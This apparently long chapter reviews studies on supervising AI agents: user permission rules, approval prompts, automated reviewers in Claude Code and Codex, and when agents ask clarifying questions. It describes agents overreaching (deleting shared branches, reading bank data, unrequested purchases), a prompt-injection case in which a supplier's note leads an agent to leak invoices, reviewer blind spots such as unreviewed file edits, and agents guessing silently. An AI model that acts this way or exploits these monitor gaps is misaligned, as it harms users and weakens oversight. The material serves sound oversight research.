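A rule that a person writes calmly beforehand might protect them better than a decision they make in the middle of a task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan tested this with 113 adults in the United States who do not work in software. In August 2026, they supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a 35-dollar ride to the airport. The other 7, which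 Yan calls overreach, went beyond what the user had asked for. They included reading the user's bank transactions, permanently deleting an old work timesheet and buying a 25-dollar lounge pass.

Each participant used one of three designs. The first group approved or refused every action. The second had an automated reviewer, which let 8 actions through and passed the other 10 to the person. The third first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

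| Design | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Average total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 34 | 142 of 238 (60%) | 18.0 | 142.1 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 166 of 308 (54%) | 10.0 | 120.0 seconds |
| Standing rules | 35 | 97 of 245 (40%) | 10.9 | 128.8 seconds, including set-up |

The rules gave the least protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8), though the difference from automated review was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not clearly save time, because people used some of the time they saved to write the rules. The estimated saving over approving each action was 12.9 seconds,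 with an interval from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost.

Unlike the one in Claude Code, the automated reviewer in this experiment could only allow an action or send it to the person. It sent all seven overreach actions to the person, so people did all of the blocking in that group. They answered 10 prompts instead of 18, but refused slightly less overreach than people who reviewed every action. Fewer prompts did not make people noticeably more vigilant over a session this short.

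The rules protected less mainly because most of them left the decision to the participants. The 35 participants wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". As a result, participants were prompted about 199 of the 245 overreach actions, and they approved 133 of them. "Allow" rules let another 15 through, and "never" rules blocked the other 31. In total, 148 overreach actions went ahead, about 90% of them with explicit approval.

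People in the rules group approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that approved each action. Part of this gap exists because people who had written a "never" rule no longer saw those prompts, and they are presumably the ones who would have refused. This alone would not change the total amount of overreach blocked, since the rules would block it instead. The total fell by 20 points, though, and the 15 automatic approvals account for at most about 6 of those. Yan's data can't explain the rest. Perhaps people who had already told the assistant to check with them saw the rule as the safeguard and took the prompt less seriously.

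Broad categories made firm rules difficult to write. A "never" rule on spending would have blocked the lounge pass but also the ride to the airport. A "never" rule on private information would have blocked nothing useful, because every action in that category was overreach. Even so, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category and only 10 chose "never". Keeping the choice open was reasonable, since they didn't know what would come up, but it led to few refusals. In 56 cases, participants were prompted to approve an action that they had said before the task the assistant should never take. They approved it in 24 of those cases.

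Approving an overreaching action in this experiment was not always a mistake. Phoning the airport to confirm the flight counted as overreach, but participants approved it 98 times out of 109, probably because they thought it was helpful. A user who knowingly agrees to 12 dollars of travel insurance has authorised it. The blocking rate therefore measures how firmly each design held the assistant to the original request, not how much harm it prevented. The approvals for reading private messages are more worrying. There were 17 out of 23 in the rules group and 12 out of 34 in the group asked to approve each action.

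The setting was also artificial in that the day took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or accounts. The three designs differed in several respects at once, so the result can't be attributed to writing rules alone. Yan also recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, to bring its size closer to that of the other groups. Among the 94 people originally randomised, the gap between the rules group and the group that approved each action was 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2), so the late additions did not create it, but only 16 of those 94 wrote rules.

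Yan suggests narrower rules based on the user's past approvals. If a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the software could propose a rule that allows messages to that person and still asks about everyone else. But repeated approvals may reflect tiredness more than preference, as Salerno and colleagues note, and a rule based on careless approvals would keep allowing messages the user hadn't properly considered. Yan recommends having the user confirm each proposed rule, but this helps only if the user reads that prompt more carefully than the earlier ones.

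Enforcing a plain-language rule also requires software that can identify which tools the rule covers. Yan built a classifier that labels what a tool can do based on its name, description and expected inputs. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action, the classifier missed 14% of the tools the rule should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary stops to 7%. The 113 participants did not encounter these labeling errors because Yan had checked every label in their simulation by hand.

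### Showing what the action would do

An approval prompt can also give the reviewer more information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what came before. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can tell only from the earlier steps that the file contains the invoices the user wanted to keep private.

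Eighty unpaid volunteers were each assigned one of four prompt designs. Each person made 12 decisions, six about unsafe requests and six about safe ones, which gave 120 decisions of each kind per design.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
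| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect seemed to help further. The adjusted difference from the log was 7.9 points in its favour, but the interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The analysis was exploratory, with only 20 people in each group. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, both designs let through 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

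Even with the barest prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The requests and the people were different, but the volunteers also had good reason to be suspicious, since half of the requests they saw were unsafe and they had only 12 decisions to make. Anthropic's testers met one bad command in a session of ordinary ones, which is closer to real work. The volunteers' results are better evidence for choosing between prompt designs than for predicting how much a developer will catch in everyday work.

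Asking users whether a design helps is a poor way to choose one. Yan's participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the least. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects, and they were often highly confident even when they missed the defects. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a new display of an agent's steps that helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

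A fuller prompt also has costs. In the 1,000-dollar branch example, suppose the reviewer's time costs 60 dollars an hour and each harmless action refused loses 20 dollars. Replacing the barest prompt with the fullest would then add about 28 cents for 17 more seconds of reading and about 1.15 dollars in extra refusals. For an action with a 1% chance of harm, it would prevent another 3.08 dollars of loss if Hossain and colleagues' catch rates held. If the chance of harm were below about 0.5%, the extra reading and refusals would cost more than the fuller prompt saved. The refusal figures are based on only 10 and 17 harmless requests refused out of 120, so a team would want its own numbers before relying on that cut-off.

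## Automated reviewers that decide which actions need a person

Someone has to read even a good approval prompt, and most prompts are for actions that would have done no harm. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore both use a second model to review the agent's actions in place of a person. It lets most actions run and blocks a few, and the agent then has to find another way. A person usually gets involved only if the agent is blocked repeatedly.

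### The branch deletion in auto mode

Suppose the branch clean-up runs in Claude Code's auto mode, and the agent proposes deleting forty branches on the shared server. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the harness checks the proposal in a fixed order and stops at the first check that produces a decision.

The harness checks standing rules first. If an administrator's rule forbids the command, the harness refuses it without consulting a model. If a rule requires approval, the user gets an ordinary approval prompt, even in auto mode. These rules match the text of a command, so they can miss the same action written in a different form. Anthropic warns that a narrow rule allowing a command can also let through a destructive option that the rule's author didn't foresee. Users concerned about this can suspend all such rules for shell commands, which adds a short wait each time.

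If no rule applies, the harness checks whether the action is routine. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder normally need no review, because the user can inspect the edits later and undo them with version control. Exceptions include protected files, such as the scripts that run whenever a terminal opens.

The deletion is neither a read nor a project edit, so it goes to the automated reviewer. The reviewer is instructed to lean towards blocking and first gives a one-word verdict. If the verdict is to allow, the command runs. Otherwise, the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the fast check, so few need the slower one.

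In the design that Anthropic described in March 2026, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and tool results, which may contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic put both back, the reviewer got worse at spotting overreach. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the least overreach but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. A drawback of the chosen design is that, in the branch clean-up, the reviewer can see the deletion pattern but not the forty branch names it matches, because the list of branches came back as a tool result.

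The reviewer must then decide whether the user authorised this particular action. Under Anthropic's rules, "clean up old branches" is too vague to cover a mass deletion, so the reviewer should block the deletion. A message that named the branches and said to delete them from the server would normally clear the block. *Ajar* (2026), which compares ways of limiting what agents may do, found that auto mode allowed every call the researchers presented when the instruction to make it came from the user. A few blocks stay in place whatever the user says, including the one on sending private data outside the organisation.

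When the harness blocks an action, it tells the agent that the action was refused, usually names the rule, and instructs the agent to look for a safer path without working around the refusal. The agent might delete only the local branches, or ask which ones the user meant. A mistaken block usually results in one extra retry.

### When a person comes back in

The reviewer in Yan's experiment sent doubtful actions to the user, but a single block in auto mode only produces a notification. The user can open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one for a retry. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session (users can't change these limits), the harness goes back to approval prompts. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action.

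False alarms alone should rarely reach these limits if they occur at random. At the 0.4% rate Anthropic reported in March, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to trigger twenty false alarms. In practice they cluster, and Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks information about the company's systems. For example, if nobody has listed the company's own storage as trusted, the reviewer may block every upload to it. The person who answers the prompt may then need to correct a setting more than restrain the agent.

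In March, a run that reached either limit ended if nobody was there to answer. Under the rules in force by November, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. This prevents a false alarm from ending a long overnight job, but it also gives a misguided agent more attempts. With a miss rate of 17%, the chance that at least one of three harmful attempts gets through is about 43%, and for ten attempts it is about 84%. These figures assume that the verdicts are independent, so they overstate the danger if the agent keeps trying near-identical commands.

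Other parts of Claude Code also block actions when no one answers. If the agent tries to delete something as important as the user's home folder, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown and blocks the command when time runs out. In November 2026, Anthropic added a setting that blocks any action that would otherwise wait at a permission prompt, so the agent can continue its turn.

Auto mode began in March as an optional preview, which Anthropic described in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It later became the default in Claude Code, and on 22 October Anthropic said it would become the default in most of its other Claude apps a week later for Pro, Max and Team users. In recent versions, however, unattended runs start in Manual mode unless the operator chooses otherwise, and the harness refuses any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it.

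### Nine misses in fifty-two

In March, Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, which it treated as harmless. The second was 52 real actions in which the agent had been overeager, meaning that it went beyond what the user wanted while trying to help. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to places it shouldn't go. Converted from percentages, the results were roughly these:

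| Test set | Errors after the fast check | Errors after both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | 850 blocked (8.5%) | 40 blocked (0.4%) |
| 52 real overeager actions | 3 or 4 missed (6.6%) | 9 missed (17%) |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks | 18 missed (1.8%) | 57 missed (5.7%) |

The slower check removed about 810 of the 850 false alarms, but it let through five or six more of the overeager actions. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much a false alarm costs. If a missed deletion loses $1,000, the extra misses cost about $104 for each harmful action the agent proposes. If each false alarm wastes $20 of work, the slower check is worth having unless more than about one action in 65 is harmful. If the agent usually recovers on its own and a false alarm wastes only $1, that threshold falls to about one in 1,300. A stricter reviewer therefore makes more sense for a company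 whose agents recover well from blocks.

Fifty-two cases are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. If 9 of 52 were missed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%, so the true rate could be half the published one or nearly double it. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because Anthropic took the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Anthropic also tuned the fast check on these cases, so it would probably miss a larger share of new ones.

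In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's shared history, when the user wanted a tidier pull request (a proposed set of changes for colleagues to review). Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but every fix did more harm than good.

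The false alarm rate comes from Anthropic's own staff, and a company with unfamiliar systems might see a higher one. Even a rate of 0.4% makes most blocks mistaken when harmful actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, then out of 10,000 actions the reviewer would block about 8 of the 10 harmful ones and 40 harmless ones, so only one block in six would be correct.

Vorwerck reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, included a block, and presents this as a sign that the reviewer is useful. But false alarms alone could produce that figure. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block. To tell whether the reviewer is useful, Gusto would have to check how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

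### Flagged sessions compared

To compare harm in real use, Anthropic had a model grade each flagged session from May and June 2026 on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of the harm, from a local change anyone could undo to company-wide damage nobody could undo (10), with deleting rows from a live database rated 7. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The 6.3% for manual sessions and 2.4% for auto mode are for harm rated 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested. Manual sessions did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

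Because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, the same gap could appear even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, including 60 seriously harmful ones, and Anthropic's safety systems flagged all the harmful ones. If the systems flagged 950 manual sessions and 2,500 auto-mode sessions in total, the harmful shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in either mode, so outsiders can't rule this out or calculate how much of the gap could be chance.

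Some users also choose their mode by how dangerous the work is. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode whenever a session touches live infrastructure, so that he can check each action by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions contain more of the work that could cause serious harm. However, differences in the amount of work per session could favour manual mode. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default, and if auto-mode sessions involve more work, each one has more chances to go wrong.

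The grades are also uncertain, because Anthropic reports no check of the model's grades against human ones. The session records probably show whether a person or an automated reviewer was approving the actions, which could have affected the grades. Even in sessions labeled "manual", a standing rule may have let the harmful action run without a person seeing it. The comparison therefore gives some reason to think that auto mode is no worse than manual approval as people actually use it, including the actions they never see. To find out whether auto mode is safer for the same work, Anthropic would need to assign the mode at random and count the harm in all sessions, flagged or not.

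### A test on ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately tested auto mode on requests like the branch clean-up. They wrote 128 prompts for four kinds of DevOps work (deploying software and keeping it running). Each prompt made the user's aim clear but left open which things to change, how far the effects could reach or how much risk was acceptable. The agent responded with 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each with a reference answer about whether it should have run.

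Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). The percentages that Ji and colleagues published are consistent with these counts:

| What happened | Should have been stopped | Should have run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran without review, as a project file edit | 51 | 42 | 93 |
| Reviewed and allowed | 64 | 47 | 111 |
| Reviewed and blocked | 27 | 22 | 49 |
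| Total | 142 | 111 | 253 |

The 51 harmful file edits never reached the reviewer, so even a perfect reviewer would have missed 36% of the actions that needed stopping. The problem was worst in clean-up tasks, where auto mode missed 92.9%. When the expected command-line tool was unavailable, the agent often edited the files that record a system's state instead, with much the same effect. Auto mode still exempts most edits inside the project folder from review. Version control can restore an edited file, but it can't undo what another program has already done after reading the edit.

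The reviewer did poorly on the actions it did receive. It blocked 27 of the 91 that needed stopping (30%) and 22 of the 69 that didn't (32%), so its blocks were almost no help in identifying harmful actions. The sample is small, so the reviewer could have had some ability to tell harmful actions from harmless ones, but it can't have been large. A reviewer like this would fail the cost rule whatever values the rule used, because blocking actions at random would work about as well.

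The gap between 17% and 81% comes mainly from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that an employee had refused or that someone had noticed later, so at least one person had found each of them objectionable. Ji and colleagues designed their tasks so that the limits of the user's permission were hard to infer, and their total also includes edits that skip review. They say the two results reflect different workloads and don't contradict each other. A team's miss rate will depend on its mix of requests. If one in five harmful actions resembled the ambiguous tasks and the rest resembled Anthropic's cases, auto mode would miss about 30% of harmful actions.

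Ji and colleagues tested auto mode in the weeks after it appeared, and Anthropic has since changed it. For instance, before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, the harness now reports to the reviewer whether there is any. Outsiders can't easily measure how much these changes help, because Anthropic has not released auto mode's source code. *Ajar* therefore had to test auto mode inside Claude Code, and lost every case in which the agent didn't propose the action to be judged. *Shall We Approve?* ran auto mode with Anthropic's rules but with GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewing model. That combination blocked only 3.9% of harmful commands, but Anthropic's own reviewing model might have done better or worse.

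### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox, an environment that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can use the internet. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the automated reviewer considers only requests that would otherwise wait for a person, most of which are requests to go beyond the sandbox. A command to delete branches on a shared server would go to review because it needs a network connection, which the standard sandbox blocks. Commands that the sandbox permits run without review, much as project edits do in Claude Code.

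| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip review | Reads, most project edits and commands that a narrow rule allows | Anything the sandbox and settings already permit |
| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages, tool calls and the project's instructions | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and their results |
| After repeated blocks | Approval prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

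The Codex reviewer can read tool results, so it could see the forty branch names that auto mode's reviewer doesn't receive, along with any hostile text among them. When repeated blocks end a turn, OpenAI calls this an interrupt, although no person has stopped anything. The user can approve a blocked action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may block it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

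Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After 4 of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have stopped the work 720 times instead of 3, which is roughly where OpenAI's claim of 200 times fewer stops comes from.

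OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved by hand. Some of the 0.9% it refused may not have been false alarms, because people approve most of what they see and may have approved requests they should have refused. The 0.9% also isn't comparable to Anthropic's 0.4%, because OpenAI counted only requests that needed approval. As a share of all actions, its reviewer's refusals come to about 0.07%.

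Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of harmful actions in artificial cases of overeager behaviour. They don't give the number of cases, and a model may find invented examples easier to recognise than the real ones that Anthropic collected. Red-teamers, who test systems by attacking them, have got harmful actions past both companies' reviewers, and neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review does not defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look ordinary or do its damage inside the sandbox.

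If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises adjusting the sandbox before loosening the reviewer's policy. A team might give the agent write access to another folder or allow the exact command that runs its tests. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's own configuration, which adds known development folders to the sandbox, requires Codex to stay inside it and turns on Auto-review for the rest. A well-chosen sandbox also limits the damage from the agent's mistakes in work that skips review, but it doesn't protect branches on the shared server once the reviewer has approved a request to delete them.

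## When an agent should stop and ask a question

An automated reviewer can block the deletion of forty shared branches, but it can't find out which branches the user wanted to remove. The agent has to ask the user for that fact, which is different from asking for permission. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* gives the example of asking which database to use for a new project.

An agent doesn't need to ask for a missing fact if it can find it by reading the repository, but it can't give itself permission. Missing facts also cause losses that approval prompts weren't meant to prevent. For example, an agent might spend an hour building the wrong report through harmless actions that a careful reviewer would approve.

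### What a question is worth

An agent should ask when the expected rework from guessing would take longer than asking. Suppose a user tells an agent to "add the new prices" to a catalogue, which could mean replacing the old prices or listing both. A wrong guess would take 40 minutes to redo, while asking would take 5 minutes, including the user's time and the agent's wait. If the agent's best guess has a 30% chance of being wrong, the expected rework is 12 minutes, so the agent should ask. If the chance is 10%, the expected rework is 4 minutes, so the agent should proceed, and preferably say in its report which reading it chose. Guessing and asking take the same time on average when the chance of a wrong guess is 12.5%.

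This assumes that the user's answer resolves the agent's uncertainty. If the user has only a 50% chance of knowing the answer, asking at a 30% chance of error saves 6 minutes on average instead of 12, which barely makes up for the interruption.

*Value of Information* (2026) extends the rule to cases with many possible questions. For each question, the agent estimates how much the answer would improve its decision, on average, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is above zero. A question is worthless if every answer would lead to the same action. In the branch clean-up, the agent doesn't need to ask whether "old" means sixty days or ninety if no branch is between sixty and ninety days old. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests agents on this by including hidden facts that would tell them more about the situation but don't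 affect the decision.

### Asking early and asking together

Asking later in a task wastes more time on average because the agent may already have done work that the answer makes useless. Suppose the catalogue job takes 40 minutes and the agent asks halfway through. There is a 30% chance that it has wasted 20 minutes, so the average loss is 6 minutes, in addition to the 5 minutes the question takes. The answer can now save only the remaining 20 minutes of work, or 6 minutes on average. After about 23 minutes, the average saving is less than the 5 minutes the question takes, so the agent might as well finish and let the user check the result, unless a remaining step can't be undone.

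*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly an answer becomes less useful as an agent works. The study used 84 tasks from which other researchers had removed information. Agents could not ask questions and instead received the missing information at a set point in the work. Agents attempted each task three times, and the table shows how often at least one attempt succeeded.

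| Missing information | Never supplied | Supplied at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, in short tool-use tasks | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Data source or tool, in short tool-use tasks | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, in code repair | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Data source or tool, in code repair | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that an agent should settle its goal within the first tenth of the work but can wait until about halfway to ask about data sources. Results on the short tasks support the advice about goals, but in code repair, learning the goal at the 90% mark still raised success by 25 points. The evidence for the advice about data sources is weaker, since each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, and the gap between 36% and 33% amounts to about one combination. A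 safer conclusion is that asking earlier is usually better, and that the size of the benefit depends on the job.

When the researchers let three models ask questions freely in simulated office work, the two that asked did so late. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

An agent can also ask too early, before it has seen enough to know what is missing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 database requests with several gaps in each. It asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it had access to the database, but only 11% when it had just the text of the request. The best time for most questions is therefore after the agent has read the relevant material and before it has built anything. *SWE-Clar* (2026)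 enforces this order in its tests. The agent inspects the files and questions a simulated client, and can write software only after the questions are over.

Grouping questions saves the user from switching attention repeatedly. Suppose 4 of the 5 minutes a question takes are spent on the interruption and 1 on the answer. Three separate questions take 15 minutes, but three asked together take 7. Once the agent has a good reason to interrupt, each extra question adds only a minute. If an error would cause 40 minutes of rework, an extra question is worth asking when the chance of error is above 2.5%, compared with 12.5% for a question asked separately.

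An agent should group questions when it has them at the same time and no answer affects whether another is needed. For example, it shouldn't ask which shared branches to keep until it knows whether the user means local or shared branches. It also shouldn't hold a question for a later group while it continues to build on a guess at the answer. Each question in a group needs its own space for an answer. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of incomplete tasks, found that the most common fault in agents' questions was poor quality, mainly because agents packed several questions into one.

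### Experiments that hide information from the agent

To test whether agents ask when they should, researchers take tasks that agents can usually do, remove important information, and provide a way to ask for it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 reports of real software faults. GPT-4o shortened each report, removing details such as error messages, and a second copy of GPT-4o played a user who had the full version. In one experiment, each agent received either the full or the shortened report and could choose whether to ask questions. One prompt merely allowed questions, while another described them as critical to success.

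| Model | Failed to ask when needed (questions allowed) | Asked needlessly (questions allowed) | Failed to ask when needed (strongly encouraged) | Asked needlessly (strongly encouraged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
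| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Llama asked about as often with a complete report as with a shortened one, so its questions did not indicate whether anything was missing. Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer mistakes of both kinds under the stronger prompt. These are old models. The test also counted only questions in the first three exchanges, so an agent that read the code for longer before asking would have been marked as failing to ask.

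In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the models to ask questions and measured how much the answers helped. All six models fixed significantly more faults than with the shortened reports alone, with a relative gain of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, but Llama reached only 54%. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions, mostly about what the user had seen go wrong. Qwen asked roughly six, including some that it could have answered from the code.

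Part of the remaining success without answers may come from memory. Trinh and colleagues avoided this set of faults because leading models had memorised many of the solutions. Instead, they built 300 tasks, half in database queries and half in code repair. Most tasks had three to five gaps, for a total of 1,131. Some gaps were missing values, such as how short a "quick" pit stop has to be, and others were ambiguous or contradictory instructions. They kept only tasks that their reference models passed at most 5% of the time without asking.

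In this table, the first figure in each cell is for database queries and the second is for code repair. Success again means succeeding in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Gaps it asked about | Questions that matched a gap | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% / 35% | 54% / 26% | 91% / 69% | 39% / 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% / 36% | 36% / 48% | 89% / 85% | 35% / 5% |
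| GPT-5.4 | 23% / 27% | 54% / 52% | 86% / 67% | 17% / 1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% / 24% | 55% / 57% | 86% / 67% | 5% / 2% |

The drop in success overstates how bad the agents were at asking questions, because a task counted as passed only if the agent had resolved every gap. An agent with a 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all of them in only 14% of attempts. The measured share of useful questions may also be too low, since the simulated person answered "irrelevant question" to anything that didn't match a planted gap, and a real colleague might have found some of those questions sensible. The most reliable finding is that agents missed many gaps, including most of those in code repair.

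Simulated users can also make asking questions look better than it is. They reply at once, don't get annoyed and have been given the right answer. *From Questions to Decisions* notes that, in comparisons with real users, simulated ones are too cooperative and inflate agents' success.

### Too many questions and confident guesses

Pu and colleagues show that a model that asks often can ask unnecessary questions. They tested five models on 285 tasks with missing information, including 100 short tool-use tasks. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its attempts at the tool-use tasks, although agents had reliably completed 20 of them without the missing information. Its success rate rose from 42% to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gained 32 points, from 39% to 71%, but gained more than twice as much per question. In code repair, however, GPT-5.2 rose from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and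 stayed at 79%. A model that asks often can therefore be the better choice if the user has time to answer.

The researchers also changed what they told Sonnet 4.5 about the user. In 300 attempts with each description, it asked 266 questions when told the user was waiting to answer and 124 when told the user was a busy executive. The answers raised average progress through the tasks by 25.6 and 16.7 points respectively. The extra 142 questions gained about 27 tasks' worth of progress, or one task's worth for about every five questions. If each question took the user 5 minutes, each additional task's worth of progress would take about 27 minutes of their time, which would be worthwhile if a failed task meant 40 minutes of rework.

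Confident guessing is harder for the user to notice, because the result often looks finished. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) gave five agents 51 datasets and told them to build a model that predicts a value. In each dataset, the researchers had renamed the column to predict and added a similar decoy column, so nothing in the data or the instructions showed which one the user meant. The agents picked the wrong column in 39% to 63% of tasks, about as often as if they had chosen at random. Their programs ran without errors, and they never mentioned the ambiguity.

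An agent can't ask about a gap it hasn't noticed. The rule for questions uses the agent's own estimate of its chance of being wrong, and an agent that has thought of only one reading will put that chance near zero. In the branch incident, an agent that never considered local branches would calculate that asking saves nothing. Someone can correct a poorly calibrated estimate, but this agent has no estimate to correct for the reading it missed.

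Pu and colleagues found that vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail altogether could make the gap easier to notice. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate mobile phones, reports that agents phrase their questions well once they decide to ask, but often fail to recognise that they need to ask.

Agents sometimes notice a gap and still don't stop to ask. Trinh and colleagues found that in 45% of one category of Claude Opus 4.6's failures, the model recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. The way developers score models may encourage this. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) examined BFCL, a leaderboard for tool use that gives no credit for stopping to ask. Adding one line to the prompt to encourage models to act raised their scores by 13.5 to 23.5 points, with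 no clear improvement in their decisions about when to act. A line discouraging action improved those decisions but lowered scores in three of the four categories.

### Better prompts and better training

A prompt mainly changes how often an agent asks. Stoisser and colleagues found that permissive prompts led agents to ask about clear tasks, while conservative ones led them to guess on ambiguous tasks. No combination of model and prompt they tested avoided both problems.

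A more promising approach gives the agent a procedure for finding gaps. *CONTRA* (2026) has a coding agent propose questions, write programs based on different possible answers, and run them. It keeps a question only if the programs behave differently, which shows that the answer would change the result. This can reveal a choice that the agent would otherwise have made without comment. With a limit of five questions, the method beat simple prompting for all four models tested, on a measure that combined gaps found and questions wasted. It requires extra computing before work begins, so it suits jobs where a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

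Training can reward useful questions directly. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, on 120 tasks. Each question that matched a gap earned 0.3 points, and each irrelevant or repeated question lost 0.1. At the end of a task, the model earned up to 1 more point, depending on the share of gaps it had found. With the per-question points alone, asking raises the expected score whenever the chance of matching a gap is above 25%, and the final reward lowers that threshold. A team whose users are busy would want a larger penalty for irrelevant or repeated questions.

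On 30 new tasks of each kind, the trained model found more gaps, asked fewer unnecessary questions and completed more tasks. Training on either database queries or code repair also improved performance on the other, which suggests that the model learned something general about noticing gaps. But training and testing used the same kind of planted gap and the same simulated person, so the results can't show how well the skill carries over to real users.

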